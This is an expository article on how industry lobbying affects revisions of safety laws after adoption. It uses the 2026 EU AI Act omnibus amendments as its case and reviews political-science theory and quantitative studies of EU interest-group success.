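# How industry lobbying shapes revisions of AI safety rules after adoption

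## How a safety rule is reopened after adoption

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to how much harm a use of AI could do. On 27 July 2026, an amending regulation postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, before any firm had to comply with them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

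Safety laws often change after they are adopted. Legislators move deadlines or rewrite the text, and officials fill in the details through later acts. Firms, campaign groups and regulators press their views at each of these points, and what they obtain can matter as much as what they obtained in the original negotiation. The legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models are very new, and these later changes may determine how long they last.

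### Adoption, entry into force and application

Adoption is the legislators' final approval of a law. In the EU, the legislators are the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The law enters into force shortly after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it part of EU law. But a duty binds nobody until its application date, and one law can have several. The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and was published on 12 July 2024. According to a timeline by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024), its bans applied from February 2025, its rules for general-purpose AI models from August 2025, and most of the rest was to follow in August 2026.

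Two years or more can pass between the vote on a safety rule and the date firms must comply with it. During that time, firms know roughly what the rule will require, national authorities are still setting themselves up, and nobody has experience of how the rule works.

### Who takes part

In principle, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws, including changes to existing ones. Parliament and the Council can amend or reject a proposal. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, closed meetings where their negotiators and the Commission's agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council then formally vote on that text.

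Before it proposes anything significant, the Commission is supposed to write an impact assessment that covers the problem, the possible remedies and their costs. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of these assessments, and Parliament and the Council also look at them, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel explains. Expert agencies and authorities give advice, which the legislators may ignore. For example, the EU's two data protection bodies published a joint opinion on the AI amendments in January 2026, as the legal news service Mondaq reported.

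*No Longer Marginal?* (Korkea-aho, 2022) describes lobbying as approaching decision-makers to influence laws and rules, or to obtain a promise that they will do nothing. Such promises matter a good deal once a law has been adopted. Companies lobby directly and through trade associations, consultancies lobby for clients, and civil society groups lobby for causes.

Industry groups also lobby over procedure. In September 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Simplification through Omnibus-packages* (2026), called for simplification to become a lasting priority at every stage of EU policy. Three months earlier, more than 60 civil society groups, unions and academics had written to the Commission to oppose its planned changes to its own law-making rules, as The Good Lobby's *The Commission’s response to our demand* (2026) recounts. The Commission's consultation on those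 rules received 288 submissions, 122 from business associations and companies and 65 from non-governmental organisations.

### The review clause

Many EU laws contain a review clause, which obliges the European Commission to evaluate the law by a set date and propose changes if needed. Under the AI Act's review clause, *Article 112*, the Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the Act more broadly by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

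The Commission decides what to conclude, but it has to disclose some of how it got there. For the first yearly check, it ran a public consultation in June and July 2025, asked the member states for their views and reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out on 20 May 2026, ten months after the consultation closed. Of the 547 responses, 150 came from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations. Most respondents did not want to remove anything from the list of banned practices or the high-risk list. Slightly more than 10% proposed further bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. These shares probably understate support for change, because the Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the lists.

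It cautiously identified one potential gap, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and marked other concerns for monitoring. Most of the Act had not yet begun to apply, so there was little experience to judge. That is a fair reason for caution, though it seems odd given that the Commission had proposed amending the same Act by a different route six months earlier.

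### The omnibus

The AI Act was reopened through an omnibus, a single proposal that amends several laws at once. There were ten omnibus packages in 2025 alone, and the AI amendments were part of the seventh. The Act lets the Commission adjust a few points in its articles under delegated powers. Most other changes to the articles, including any change to the list of bans, need new legislation, which the Commission proposes and both Parliament and the Council must approve.

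An adopted rule can be revised quickly. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*, Parliament settled its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 and trilogues began the same day. The negotiators had a deal by 7 May, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, a little over eight months after the proposal and six days before the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

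Outsiders can read the proposal, Parliament's position and the final law, but they cannot watch the trilogues and can see only part of the preparation. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, lists a four-week call for evidence that drew 513 responses, a panel of small firms, a "reality check" at which stakeholders described their experience of the rules, and many bilateral meetings.

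The Commission did not write an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects that the package made substantive changes without properly assessing their effects. The Commission's claim about options seems wrong. It had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards, with a latest possible date. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so there were at least two options to compare.

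The Commission has also skipped steps in three cases on the grounds that they were urgent, leaving out impact assessments and public consultations. One was the first omnibus package, on company sustainability rules, where Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found maladministration in November 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June 2026, with the ombudsman promising to keep watching.

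By then the European Commission had responded with *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), whose criteria for urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Alberto Alemanno, a law professor and the founder of The Good Lobby, notes in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board may judge the evidence behind an urgent proposal but not whether it was urgent. The Commission replies that full assessments take time and that it needs room to act fast, and some emergencies surely do call for that. But the political context criterion is broad enough to cover almost anything the Commission wants to do soon.

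An omnibus can also tighten a rule. The same regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and brings the number of prohibited practices to nine, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission had not included the ban in its proposal. Negotiators agreed on it about two weeks before the Commission identified the gap in its yearly review.

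### Delegated and implementing acts

A law can also let the Commission change or complete parts of it without a new legislative procedure. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use a delegated act to add uses to the high-risk list or remove them, and to adjust the thresholds that decide which general-purpose AI models count as posing systemic risk. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it will not lower overall protection.

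Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act, but either can block it by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. If neither objects, the act enters into force, so in practice the burden of acting lies with whoever opposes the draft. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final amending regulation, keeps this arrangement and gives the Commission a new power to limit some high-risk duties where other product laws already give equal protection. Parliament or the Council can also withdraw a power from the Commission altogether.

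Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a law. The Commission submits its draft to a committee of member-state officials, a system known as comitology, and Parliament has no veto. The committees meet in private. The Commission publishes agendas and voting results, but the summary records do not give each government's position. A committee can vote on a draft at a single meeting, so a change can pass in weeks. A lobbyist who wants to follow the draft needs contacts in national ministries as well as in Brussels.

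### Standards, guidance and codes of practice

Harmonised standards define much of what a technical duty means in practice. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows one is presumed to meet the law. The drafting takes years and happens in technical committees, where industry experts do much of the work and outsiders would struggle to follow the process.

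Slow work in a standards committee can also become an argument for amending a law to change its dates. Parliament and the Council gave late standards, along with delays involving national authorities, as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. This doesn't show that anyone delayed the standards on purpose.

The Commission issues guidance on its own authority and when it chooses, usually after some consultation. Guidance does not bind the courts, but most firms will base their plans on it. The 2025 proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines on the AI Act in preparation, covering topics from incident reporting to the classification of high-risk systems. In the yearly review, respondents asked whether the high-risk list covers tenant screening or motor insurance. The Act's text does not answer such questions, and the Commission left many of them to the coming guidelines.

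Codes of practice describe how a firm can meet its duties, and they matter most to developers of general-purpose AI models. Until July 2026 the Commission could approve such a code through an implementing act, which would have involved a committee of national officials. The European Parliament and Council removed that step, reasoning that the codes have limited legal effect. Developers may still rely on a code once officials have found it adequate.

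### Proposing nothing

The least visible decision is to leave a rule as it is. If the Commission drops a planned update, the old standard stays in place, and if it never adopts the act meant to specify a duty, that duty can stay vague. The Commission decides this alone and faces no general deadline, and there may be no document to criticise.

In April 2026 the European Commission reported that it had deprioritised about 30% of the delegated and implementing acts planned for that year. In the same month it shelved its revision of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. A firm gains from such inaction when its existing duty is lax or unfinished, but if the duty is strict, the firm will want the rule reopened.

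### What the Transparency Register leaves out

The starting point for tracing lobbying on these routes is the EU Transparency Register, a public database in which organisations state who they are and what interests they represent. In 2022 it held data on over 13,000 lobbyists. Korkea-aho noted that year that registration was voluntary and that the institutions had few tools to make anyone register or disclose information. Senior Commission staff and the members of Parliament in charge of a file also had to record their meetings in online calendars. These entries show that a meeting took place and roughly what it was about, but not what the visitor asked for.

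The gaps in lobbying disclosure are wider after adoption than before. National officials on comitology committees are subject to their own countries' lobbying rules, and only seven member states had a lobbying law in 2022. The register does not cover standards committees.

Targeted consultations are another weak spot. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By Invitation Only*, compared meeting records with corporate lobbying positions on the first omnibus and concluded that large companies and interests linked to the United States were over-represented in closed consultations. They warn that the Commission's revised procedure, which it was still working on in October 2026, sets no registration or balance requirements for events such as reality checks. The researchers work for Transparency International EU, which campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, and their meeting data measure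 access but don't show whether it changed the text.

### What influence means and how researchers look for it

A group influences a rule when the rule would have been different without the group's efforts. Nobody can observe what the rule would have been. Suppose a trade association asks for a delay, the technical standards run late, and legislators grant the delay. They might have granted it because of the late standards even if the association had not asked.

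Researchers usually use one of three methods to judge whether lobbying influenced a rule. Preference attainment compares the outcome and the status quo (the rule that stays in force if no change is agreed) with what each group wanted. Its main weakness is that a group may get what it wanted only because others with more power wanted the same thing. Text comparison looks for shared demands or wording in lobbying papers and legal drafts, but a match cannot prove who took the idea from whom, and a proposal that never appeared leaves no text to compare. Process tracing tests rival explanations of one event against its documented sequence of steps, for instance by checking whether officials decided on a delay before or after an industry association's letter reached them. It comes closest to showing cause, but it covers one case at a time and depends on the records the participants kept.

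## Theory of why influence shifts once a law is in force

Firms may have more or less influence when legislators revise a law than when they first pass it, even though much the same companies and campaign groups take part both times. If the first negotiation fails, there is no law, whereas if a later one fails, the existing law stays in place. Fewer people are also paying attention by then. Some political scientists' arguments imply that these differences help firms gain influence after adoption, while others imply that they make adopted rules hard to change.

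### Few payers and many beneficiaries

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups struggle to organise. Each member gains only a little from a shared good and enjoys it whether or not they helped obtain it, so most leave the work to others. Clean air is a standard example. The political scientist Melnick explains that each citizen who wants clean air gains a little from a rule, while a handful of companies bear most of the cost.

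James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* describes the four combinations, two of which matter here. In "entrepreneurial politics", a few bear the costs and many benefit, as when legislators close a loophole, so somebody has to take up the cause of people who will not organise themselves. In "client politics", a few benefit and many bear the costs, and the beneficiaries meet little resistance.

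A new safety duty is a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a few firms bear its costs while the benefits are spread across the public. If a proposal to weaken the same duty comes two years later, the savings go to those firms and the extra risk is spread thinly across everyone else, which makes it client politics. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect firms to do better in revisions than in the original negotiation.

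According to a summary of his edited volume *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson thought the theory that industries capture their regulators was misguided. The summary says he sent students to study government agencies to test economic theories of regulation, especially that one.

Industry is not always united, and its opponents sometimes receive public funding. Rasmussen (2012), in *Is the European Parliament still a policy champion for environmental interests*, studied a 2011 EU law on carbon dioxide emissions from vans using documents, lobbying letters and 27 interviews. Environmental groups received about €9 million in EU funding that year, and ten of the largest coordinate their positions. Manufacturers from different countries had fought one another over an earlier law for passenger cars. The van market was more uniform, the manufacturers largely agreed, and Parliament settled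 for weaker targets and lower penalties than the Commission had proposed. Rasmussen attributes this partly to lopsided lobbying and partly to changes in how Parliament negotiates and how its committees work together.

People also mobilise more readily against a loss than for a gain. Before a rule is adopted, this favours firms, which stand to lose money. Once the rule applies, weakening it takes a protection away from the public, which might fight back if it noticed.

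### Attention after the vote

Anthony Downs, writing about the environment in 1972, thought that public interest in most problems follows a cycle. People discover a problem with alarm, become enthusiastic about solving it, realise what a solution would cost, and gradually lose interest. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for this pattern by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or closed an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, but activity did not fall back to its earlier level. In areas that peaked around the middle of the period, it was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. This evidence is indirect because it covers changes to organisations, not rules, but a surge of interest does seem to leave behind offices whose staff work on the problem full time.

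Apart from those officials, the people who keep paying attention to a rule are mostly the ones who have to comply with it. Pepper Culpepper calls the result quiet politics. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied national rules on hostile takeovers, which matter a great deal to workers and managers but rarely interest voters. He concluded that managers got the rules they wanted through lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not through campaign donations. In the concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he writes that business loses this advantage as voters begin to care.

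Standards committees and comitology fit this description well. Culpepper (2021) points out in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that leaving decisions to committees of experts favours business because firms appoint or employ many of the experts. Disagreement among firms can undo this advantage. When it became clear that the British government would impose harsh structural reforms after the financial crisis, the large banks stopped defending their common interests and each defended its own. Press coverage can also undo it by making politicians think that voters are paying attention.

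Public attention doesn't always protect a law that helps the public. In 1988 the US Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged richer pensioners an extra premium. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum of $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013).

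### What firms know

During the first negotiation, all sides argue about forecasts. By the time of a revision, firms can document their auditors' bills and hours of staff time, but there is no comparable record of the accidents a rule prevented.

Governments need this kind of knowledge to write technical rules, and Morgan and Ibsen's *Quiet Politics and the power of business* gives that need as one reason for business influence on issues few voters follow. Time pressure adds to this influence. Rasmussen notes that the Commission often spends three or four years preparing a proposal, while the member of Parliament in charge of a file has only a few months to write a report and relies heavily on interest groups to explain the technical material. Firms have a reason to overstate their costs. Officials know this and can discount what they hear, but without figures of their own they have to guess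 by how much.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that lobbying is usually persuasion, because lobbyists in the US Congress mostly approach legislators who already agree with them. The paper argues that lobbyists supply these allies with information, political intelligence and labour, so that busy legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do. On this view, expertise is of little use to a trade association unless its allies have a chance to act, which a revision gives them. Campaign groups can help their own allies in the same way, but only if they can pay somebody to keep tracking the law after the vote.

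### What a delay is worth

A firm can gain from a postponement even if the duty never changes. For example, if complying would cost a one-off €10 million and money is worth 8% a year to the firm, a two-year postponement saves it about €1.4 million. If there is also a one-in-four chance that legislators drop the duty during the delay, the expected saving rises to about €3.6 million. In general, the expected saving is C × [1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T], where C is the cost, p the chance that the duty disappears during the delay, r the yearly return on money and T the number of years. If a cost recurs every year, such as an audit, the firm avoids paying it until the duty starts.

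A delay also postpones a rule's benefits, and Patashnik and Zelizer argue that late benefits make a law easier to undo. The US Social Security Act of 1935 collected payroll taxes from 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942, so older people had little reason to defend it, and in 1939 Congress brought the payments forward to 1940. Patashnik and Zelizer are writing about benefit cheques. The benefits of a safety rule are much harder to see, so even fewer beneficiaries will presumably defend it, and before the rule applies there may be none.

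Some delays help a rule survive. If firms cannot yet find out how to comply, starting on schedule could cause confusion that discredits the whole law. Patashnik and Zelizer cite the judgement that a new policy's survival depends perhaps most of all on whether it seems to work. But a delay hurts a firm that prepared on time, because its competitors can postpone an expense it has already paid.

### What holds a rule in place

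Policy feedback is the idea that a policy changes the politics around it once it is in place. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews the research. Some policies create beneficiaries who then organise. American Civil War veterans, for example, organised after Congress first made their pensions more generous, and went on to demand further increases. Other policies lead people to make commitments that they cannot easily reverse. Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions, so a switch to private pensions would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. Pierson thinks this partly explains why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system.

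A safety rule could become entrenched in a similar way. A firm that has trained staff, bought testing equipment and rewritten its contracts may well want to keep the rule, because it would get little of that money back after a repeal, and its competitors would be spared the same expense. Its support should be firmer if most of the expense came at the start, since repeal would then save it little. If the expense recurs every year, the firm still has a reason to ask for a lighter version.

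Companies that sell compliance services also have a stake in keeping a law. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that rules with widely spread benefits tend to last when they create institutions that favour the public, or when service providers earn enough from the rules to defend them. For a safety law, these providers would be auditors and testing laboratories. Wansley (2015) recommends that supporters of public-interest regulation sometimes "fight fire with fire" when powerful private groups oppose it. Deliberately creating such providers would be one way to do that.

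Peters and Hogwood note that new agencies have jobs and powers to protect, and that the groups they serve often gain a right to be consulted. But Pierson finds this the least well-established part of the theory, and describes research on feedback in general as mostly anecdotal.

Feedback can also strengthen a rule's opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel, a historian of business lobbying, on the American regulations of the early 1970s. These regulations covered many industries at once and made executives more aware of their common interests, and business organisations that represented them all formed or revived. The AI Act also covers many industries.

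Patashnik and Zelizer compare two American reforms to show how much a reform's survival depends on the institutions and procedures it leaves in place. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had shielded them from competition, and the reform lasted. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 didn't change the procedure for passing tax bills, and the loopholes came back. Like the 1986 act, an EU safety law leaves the lawmaking procedure in place, so the Commission can still propose amendments to it.

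Nearly all of these defences take time to form, and few exist before the application date, so any protection that feedback gives the rules is weakest until then.

### Who decides what to propose

Legislators have to agree before a law changes, which also protects it, but how much depends on who writes the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on local public spending, such as American school budgets. An official proposes a budget, residents vote yes or no, and a fixed fallback applies if they vote no. The official can win approval for any budget that the middle voter likes at least as much as the fallback, even if it isn't that voter's favorite, so a worse fallback lets the official get more.

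Suppose the strictness of a safety law is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and everyone prefers the outcome closest to their own ideal. Parliament's ideal is 6. The pivotal member of the Council, the government whose vote completes the required majority, has an ideal of 5. There is no law yet, which counts as 1. The Commission's ideal is 7, and it proposes 7. Parliament accepts because 7 is one step from its ideal, while 1 is five steps away. The Council member also accepts because 7 is two steps from its ideal, while 1 is four steps away.

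Some years later the law stands at 7 and a new Commission has an ideal of 4. It cannot get 4, because Parliament's ideal is 6 and the existing law is closer to that. It can get 5, which is the Council member's ideal and is as close to Parliament's ideal as 7 is (the model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes). The law moves from 7 to 5 although no legislator has changed their mind. Any lobbying that mattered was aimed at choosing or persuading the Commission.

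Suppose instead that Parliament and the pivotal Council member now both want 8. They would vote for a stricter law, but this Commission does not propose one, so the law stays at 7.

The first Commission was in a strong position because the alternative to its proposal was no law. If national rules had already put the starting point at 4, it could have got only 6. When a later Commission proposes a revision, the fallback is the existing law, which is usually better for legislators than no law. But if a duty is about to start and the standards for meeting it are unfinished, few legislators like that fallback, and they will probably accept a bigger change than they would have a year earlier. The Commission can benefit from this without having planned it.

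The example assumes that legislators can only vote yes or no, but they can also amend. *Logrolling in the European Union* (Crombez 1997) models an earlier version of the EU procedure, in which Parliament can put its own text to the Council. If the Council refuses, both vote on the Commission's original. In the first round the Commission again proposes 7, Parliament offers 6, and the Council member accepts 6 because the alternative is 7. Amendments therefore make the initial law milder but much harder to undo, because the later Commission cannot move it away from 6, which is Parliament's ideal.

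If the law stands at 7, Parliament gains little from the power to amend. The later Commission proposes 5. Parliament would like to amend this to 6, but the Council member refuses because 5 is its ideal, so Parliament again has to choose between 5 and 7. Under a different bargaining procedure, the two might settle anywhere from 5 to 6.

Amendments matter most when the legislators want to raise the law's strictness to 8. Any Commission proposal then gives them an opening, and they can turn a proposed cut to 5 into an increase to 8. If the Commission foresees this, it will leave the law alone. Reopening a law is therefore risky for firms too. BMW opposed a provision in the vans law partly because it feared that the cars law would be next. The legislators did add a ban to the AI omnibus.

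In Crombez's model, the Council is also harder to move than it would be with a single pivotal member. In 1997 a proposal needed 62 of 87 votes, so tightening a law required the consent of a fairly lax government, and loosening one required the consent of a fairly strict government. If the government whose consent is needed for loosening has an ideal of 6.5, the later Commission can bring the law down from 7 only to 6. The voting weights have changed since then, but the Council still needs more than a simple majority.

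An omnibus may give the Commission some of this power back. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, fitting each to the law as it then stands. With enough issues to decide, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial law, even if the voters anticipate the later proposals. It is unclear how far this result applies to two chambers that can amend proposals, but bundling issues does give the Commission more to trade.

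### Predictions

Firms should win more often in revisions that loosen a duty than they did at adoption, especially before the application date. They should do best where the rule is stricter than both Parliament and the Council now want, and where the change passes through committees that get little press coverage. Later, firms that have already complied should defend the rule against their competitors. It would count against the feedback argument if legislators loosened ten-year-old rules as readily as ones that had not yet applied, and against Culpepper's argument if firms did equally well on front-page issues.

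Revisions that tighten a law should be rare, and campaign groups should seldom achieve them alone. They need either a willing Commission or a proposal on another point that legislators can amend, and they probably also need a scandal. Firms often win because the Commission proposes nothing, as with the shelved REACH revision, so a study of proposals alone will miss those wins.

Delay should be the easiest change for firms to obtain. A legislator who would never vote to abolish a duty may vote to postpone it, and a regulator that is not ready may also ask for a postponement. Most delays should come shortly before a duty applies, when letting it take effect as written looks worst, and the most vocal business opponents of delay should be firms that prepared on time. Duties postponed once should also be more likely to be weakened later than similar duties that started on schedule. A fair test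 would compare duties whose standards were equally late.

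## Statistical studies of who wins when EU laws are made

Large studies of EU lobbying mostly find that business does no better than other interests. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that it does worse than citizen groups, which campaign for causes unconnected with their members' jobs. How far these findings count against the prediction that firms gain ground after adoption depends on why business lost and what the researchers counted as losing, because the data come from laws still being made, most of which added or tightened duties.

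### Seventy proposals and 112 disputes

Dür and colleagues interviewed the Commission officials responsible for 70 proposals made between 2008 and 2010. The officials named 112 points on which outside groups had disagreed and placed the parties to each dispute on a scale from 0 to 100, with the two furthest apart at the ends. They also marked the final outcome and the "reversion point", where the rule would have stood if the negotiations had failed. The data cover 1,043 advocates, 651 of them from business, with an organisation counted once for each dispute it joined.

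One dispute was about tyre noise. Tyre and car makers wanted to keep the existing limits (0), and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The legislators settled on 70 to 74 decibels, depending on the width of the tyre. The official placed this outcome three quarters of the way from the industry's position to the environmental groups'.

A group won if the outcome was more than five points closer to its ideal than the reversion point was, and lost if it was more than five points further away. By this measure, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors won and 44% lost. The gap remains after controlling for media coverage, technical knowledge, distance from the Commission's position and several other factors. The model predicts success for 77% of citizen groups and 47% of business actors, and individual firms do about as badly as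 trade associations. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen make the milder claim that business is no more influential than other interests.

Dür and colleagues argue that business lost because it was defending a status quo with little regulation. More than a third of the business actors wanted exactly what a failed negotiation would have left in place, while the Commission, Parliament and the citizen groups all wanted more regulation. The Commission has little money to hand out, so it expands its role mainly by regulating. Because a failed proposal damages its reputation, it mostly proposes what it expects to pass. Of the 125 proposals it introduced in 2008, 108 had completed the procedure when the researchers counted, and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Anyone who defends the status quo against a Commission proposal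 is therefore likely to lose. In February 2015, Dür and colleagues expected the same pattern in the negotiations, then still under way, on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Business did better in quieter disputes. On a scale from −100 to +100, its average score was −8.7 where groups disagreed sharply and +9.6 where they did not. It scored +23.6 where Parliament was only consulted, against −2.6 where Parliament shared the decision with the Council. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, business averaged +7.7. These results fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics, although the amount of press coverage made no measurable difference. That may be because the researchers left out most obscure proposals, as nearly all those in the sample had appeared in at least two of five newspapers. The study did not cover changes made in comitology or in standards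 committees.

The positions in the data look reliable. The researchers compared 251 of them with the groups' consultation papers, and the two sources agreed closely. The outcome placements are harder to check because they depend on the judgement of officials whose own proposals were at stake.

### How the score works

The percentages come from a score for each group in each dispute. It is the distance from the group's ideal to the reversion point, minus the distance from its ideal to the outcome:

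score = |x − R| − |x − O|

Here x is the group's ideal, R the reversion point and O the outcome. A positive score means the outcome suits the group better than a failed negotiation would have.

Suppose a firm's ideal is 2 and a citizen group's is 9 on the 0-to-10 strictness scale from the agenda-setting example. Adoption moves the rule from 1 to 7. The firm goes from one step away from its ideal to five, so it scores −4. The citizen group goes from eight steps away to two, so it scores +6. Some years later, a revision moves the rule from 7 to 5, which gives the firm +2 and the citizen group −2. Across adoption and revision, the firm's total is −2 and the citizen group's is +4.

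| What the researcher scores | Baseline | Outcome | Firm (ideal 2) | Citizen group (ideal 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1 | 7 | −4 | +6 |
| Revision | 7 | 5 | +2 | −2 |
| Both steps together | 1 | 5 | −2 | +4 |
| Adoption, scored from a first draft at 8 | 8 | 7 | +1 | −1 |

In this example, a researcher who looks only at the revision will report that business won, but one who compares the outcome with the time before the law will report that it lost. The revision score is the relevant one for studying who gains influence after adoption. The combined score shows that campaigners are still better off than they would be without the law.

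Leaving out the reversion point would also change which side appears to win. In the data of Dür and colleagues, the median reversion point was 0, the median business position 27, the median outcome 50 and the median citizen group position 100. The outcome was 23 points from the business position and 50 points from the citizen group position, so business would look like the winner if only those distances were measured. But compared with the reversion point, the outcome was 50 points closer to what citizen groups wanted and 4 points closer to what business wanted.

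The formula also prevents any group that wants exactly the reversion point from scoring above zero, however well it lobbies. Dür and colleagues repeated the analysis without such groups and got the same findings, so this limit does not explain the gap between business and citizen groups.

Scoring a postponement requires care in choosing the baseline. Suppose legislators have adopted a duty at 7 that does not yet apply, so firms are still under the old rule at 1. If the legislators postpone the duty, a researcher who uses the current rule as the baseline will give everybody a score of zero, because nothing has changed yet. But without an agreement to postpone, the duty would have started on schedule, so the reversion point is 7. Measured from there, the firm scores +4 and the citizen group −6 for as long as the delay lasts, the reverse of their scores at adoption. Dür and colleagues asked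 officials what would have happened without an agreement, and noted that this can differ from the current rule when a law is about to expire. The same is true when a duty is about to begin.

### Coalitions and the information they supply

Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"), studied 2,696 interest groups and 56 Commission proposals made between 2000 and 2008. She found no systematic difference in lobbying success between companies, groups that represent a section of society, such as farmers, and groups that campaign for a cause.

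Before each of these proposals, the Commission published a preliminary draft and invited comments. Klüver used Wordfish, a program that places texts on a single line by comparing how often they use each word. On this line she placed the groups' submissions, the preliminary draft, the official proposal and, for 42 of the proposals, the final law. She counted a group as successful if the proposal or the law was closer to its submission than the preliminary draft had been. Klüver also asked 347 groups who their allies and opponents were, and Wordfish had put about 80% of them on the side that matched their answers.

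She mainly studied coalitions. She counted all groups on the same side of the preliminary draft as one coalition, whether or not they worked together, and used the number of words they submitted to measure the information they supplied. When a coalition's share of the words rises from 25% to 50%, its members' predicted chance of success rises by about 13 percentage points while the Commission is preparing its proposal, and by about 10 points in the negotiations that follow. The length of a group's own submission makes no measurable difference. A large company that stands alone can therefore do worse than a small campaign group whose allies write a lot.

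Klüver measures success from the Commission's first draft, as in the last row of the table, which probably explains part of her disagreement with Dür and colleagues. If the draft stood at 8 and the law ended at 7, she would count the firm as successful and the citizen group as unsuccessful, although the law moved the rule six steps in the citizen group's direction. Her baseline captures gains made while the text was under discussion, but not anything the groups achieved before the draft appeared.

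She also recorded whether the EU already had a law on the subject, which is the closest these studies come to comparing adoption with revision. This made no statistically significant difference to groups' success. But the test covers all groups together, so it cannot show whether firms did better at the expense of campaigners, and it does not distinguish amendments that tighten a law from those that loosen it. The sample also excludes REACH, the chemicals regulation, because more than 6,000 groups took part in its consultation, and analysing that consultation would have taken more work than all the others in the study combined.

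The number of words is a rough measure of information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) measures evidence more directly by counting citations in public comments on AI rules. It reports that civil society groups cited sources 2.3 times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more government and legal sources than individual firms did, which suggests that firms leave some of this work to the associations and supports Klüver's decision to count coalitions. The citation counts do not show whether the citations changed any rule.

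If information works as Klüver describes, it matters who still sends submissions when a law comes up for revision. Møller (2025), in *Climate policy strategies and corporate mobilisation in the European Union*, paired 1,551 companies and business associations with each of 142 EU consultations on climate and energy, held from 2017 to 2022. Businesses were more likely to respond, and supplied more technical information, when a proposal applied to them directly. Møller counts the removal of an obligation as a direct effect, so a proposal to loosen a duty should draw responses from the firms bound by it. Auditors and testing laboratories would be affected only indirectly, by losing customers, so they may defend the law less actively than policy feedback theory suggests.

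### Money and public opinion in climate policy

De Bruycker and Colli (2023), in *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, studied how much money and public support help a group succeed in lobbying. They chose six climate issues on which Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, had polled citizens between 2012 and 2014. From news coverage and a survey of lobbyists, they identified 157 active groups, of which 109 had taken a clear position. They took each group's lobbying budget from the Transparency Register. They counted a group that wanted stricter policy as successful if the EU adopted a binding measure on the issue, and a group that opposed stricter policy as successful if it did not.

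Groups that spent more than €1 million a year on lobbying had a predicted success rate of 87%, compared with 71% for those that spent €100,000 or less. Public opinion made a larger difference. A group had a 34% chance of success if 40% of citizens shared its position, and an 85% chance if 60% did. Money helped only when between 40% and 72% of citizens agreed with the group. Groups with more support than that were likely to succeed anyway. Lobbyists surveyed did not rate groups with popular positions as more influential, so De Bruycker and Colli think policymakers were probably responding to the public directly.

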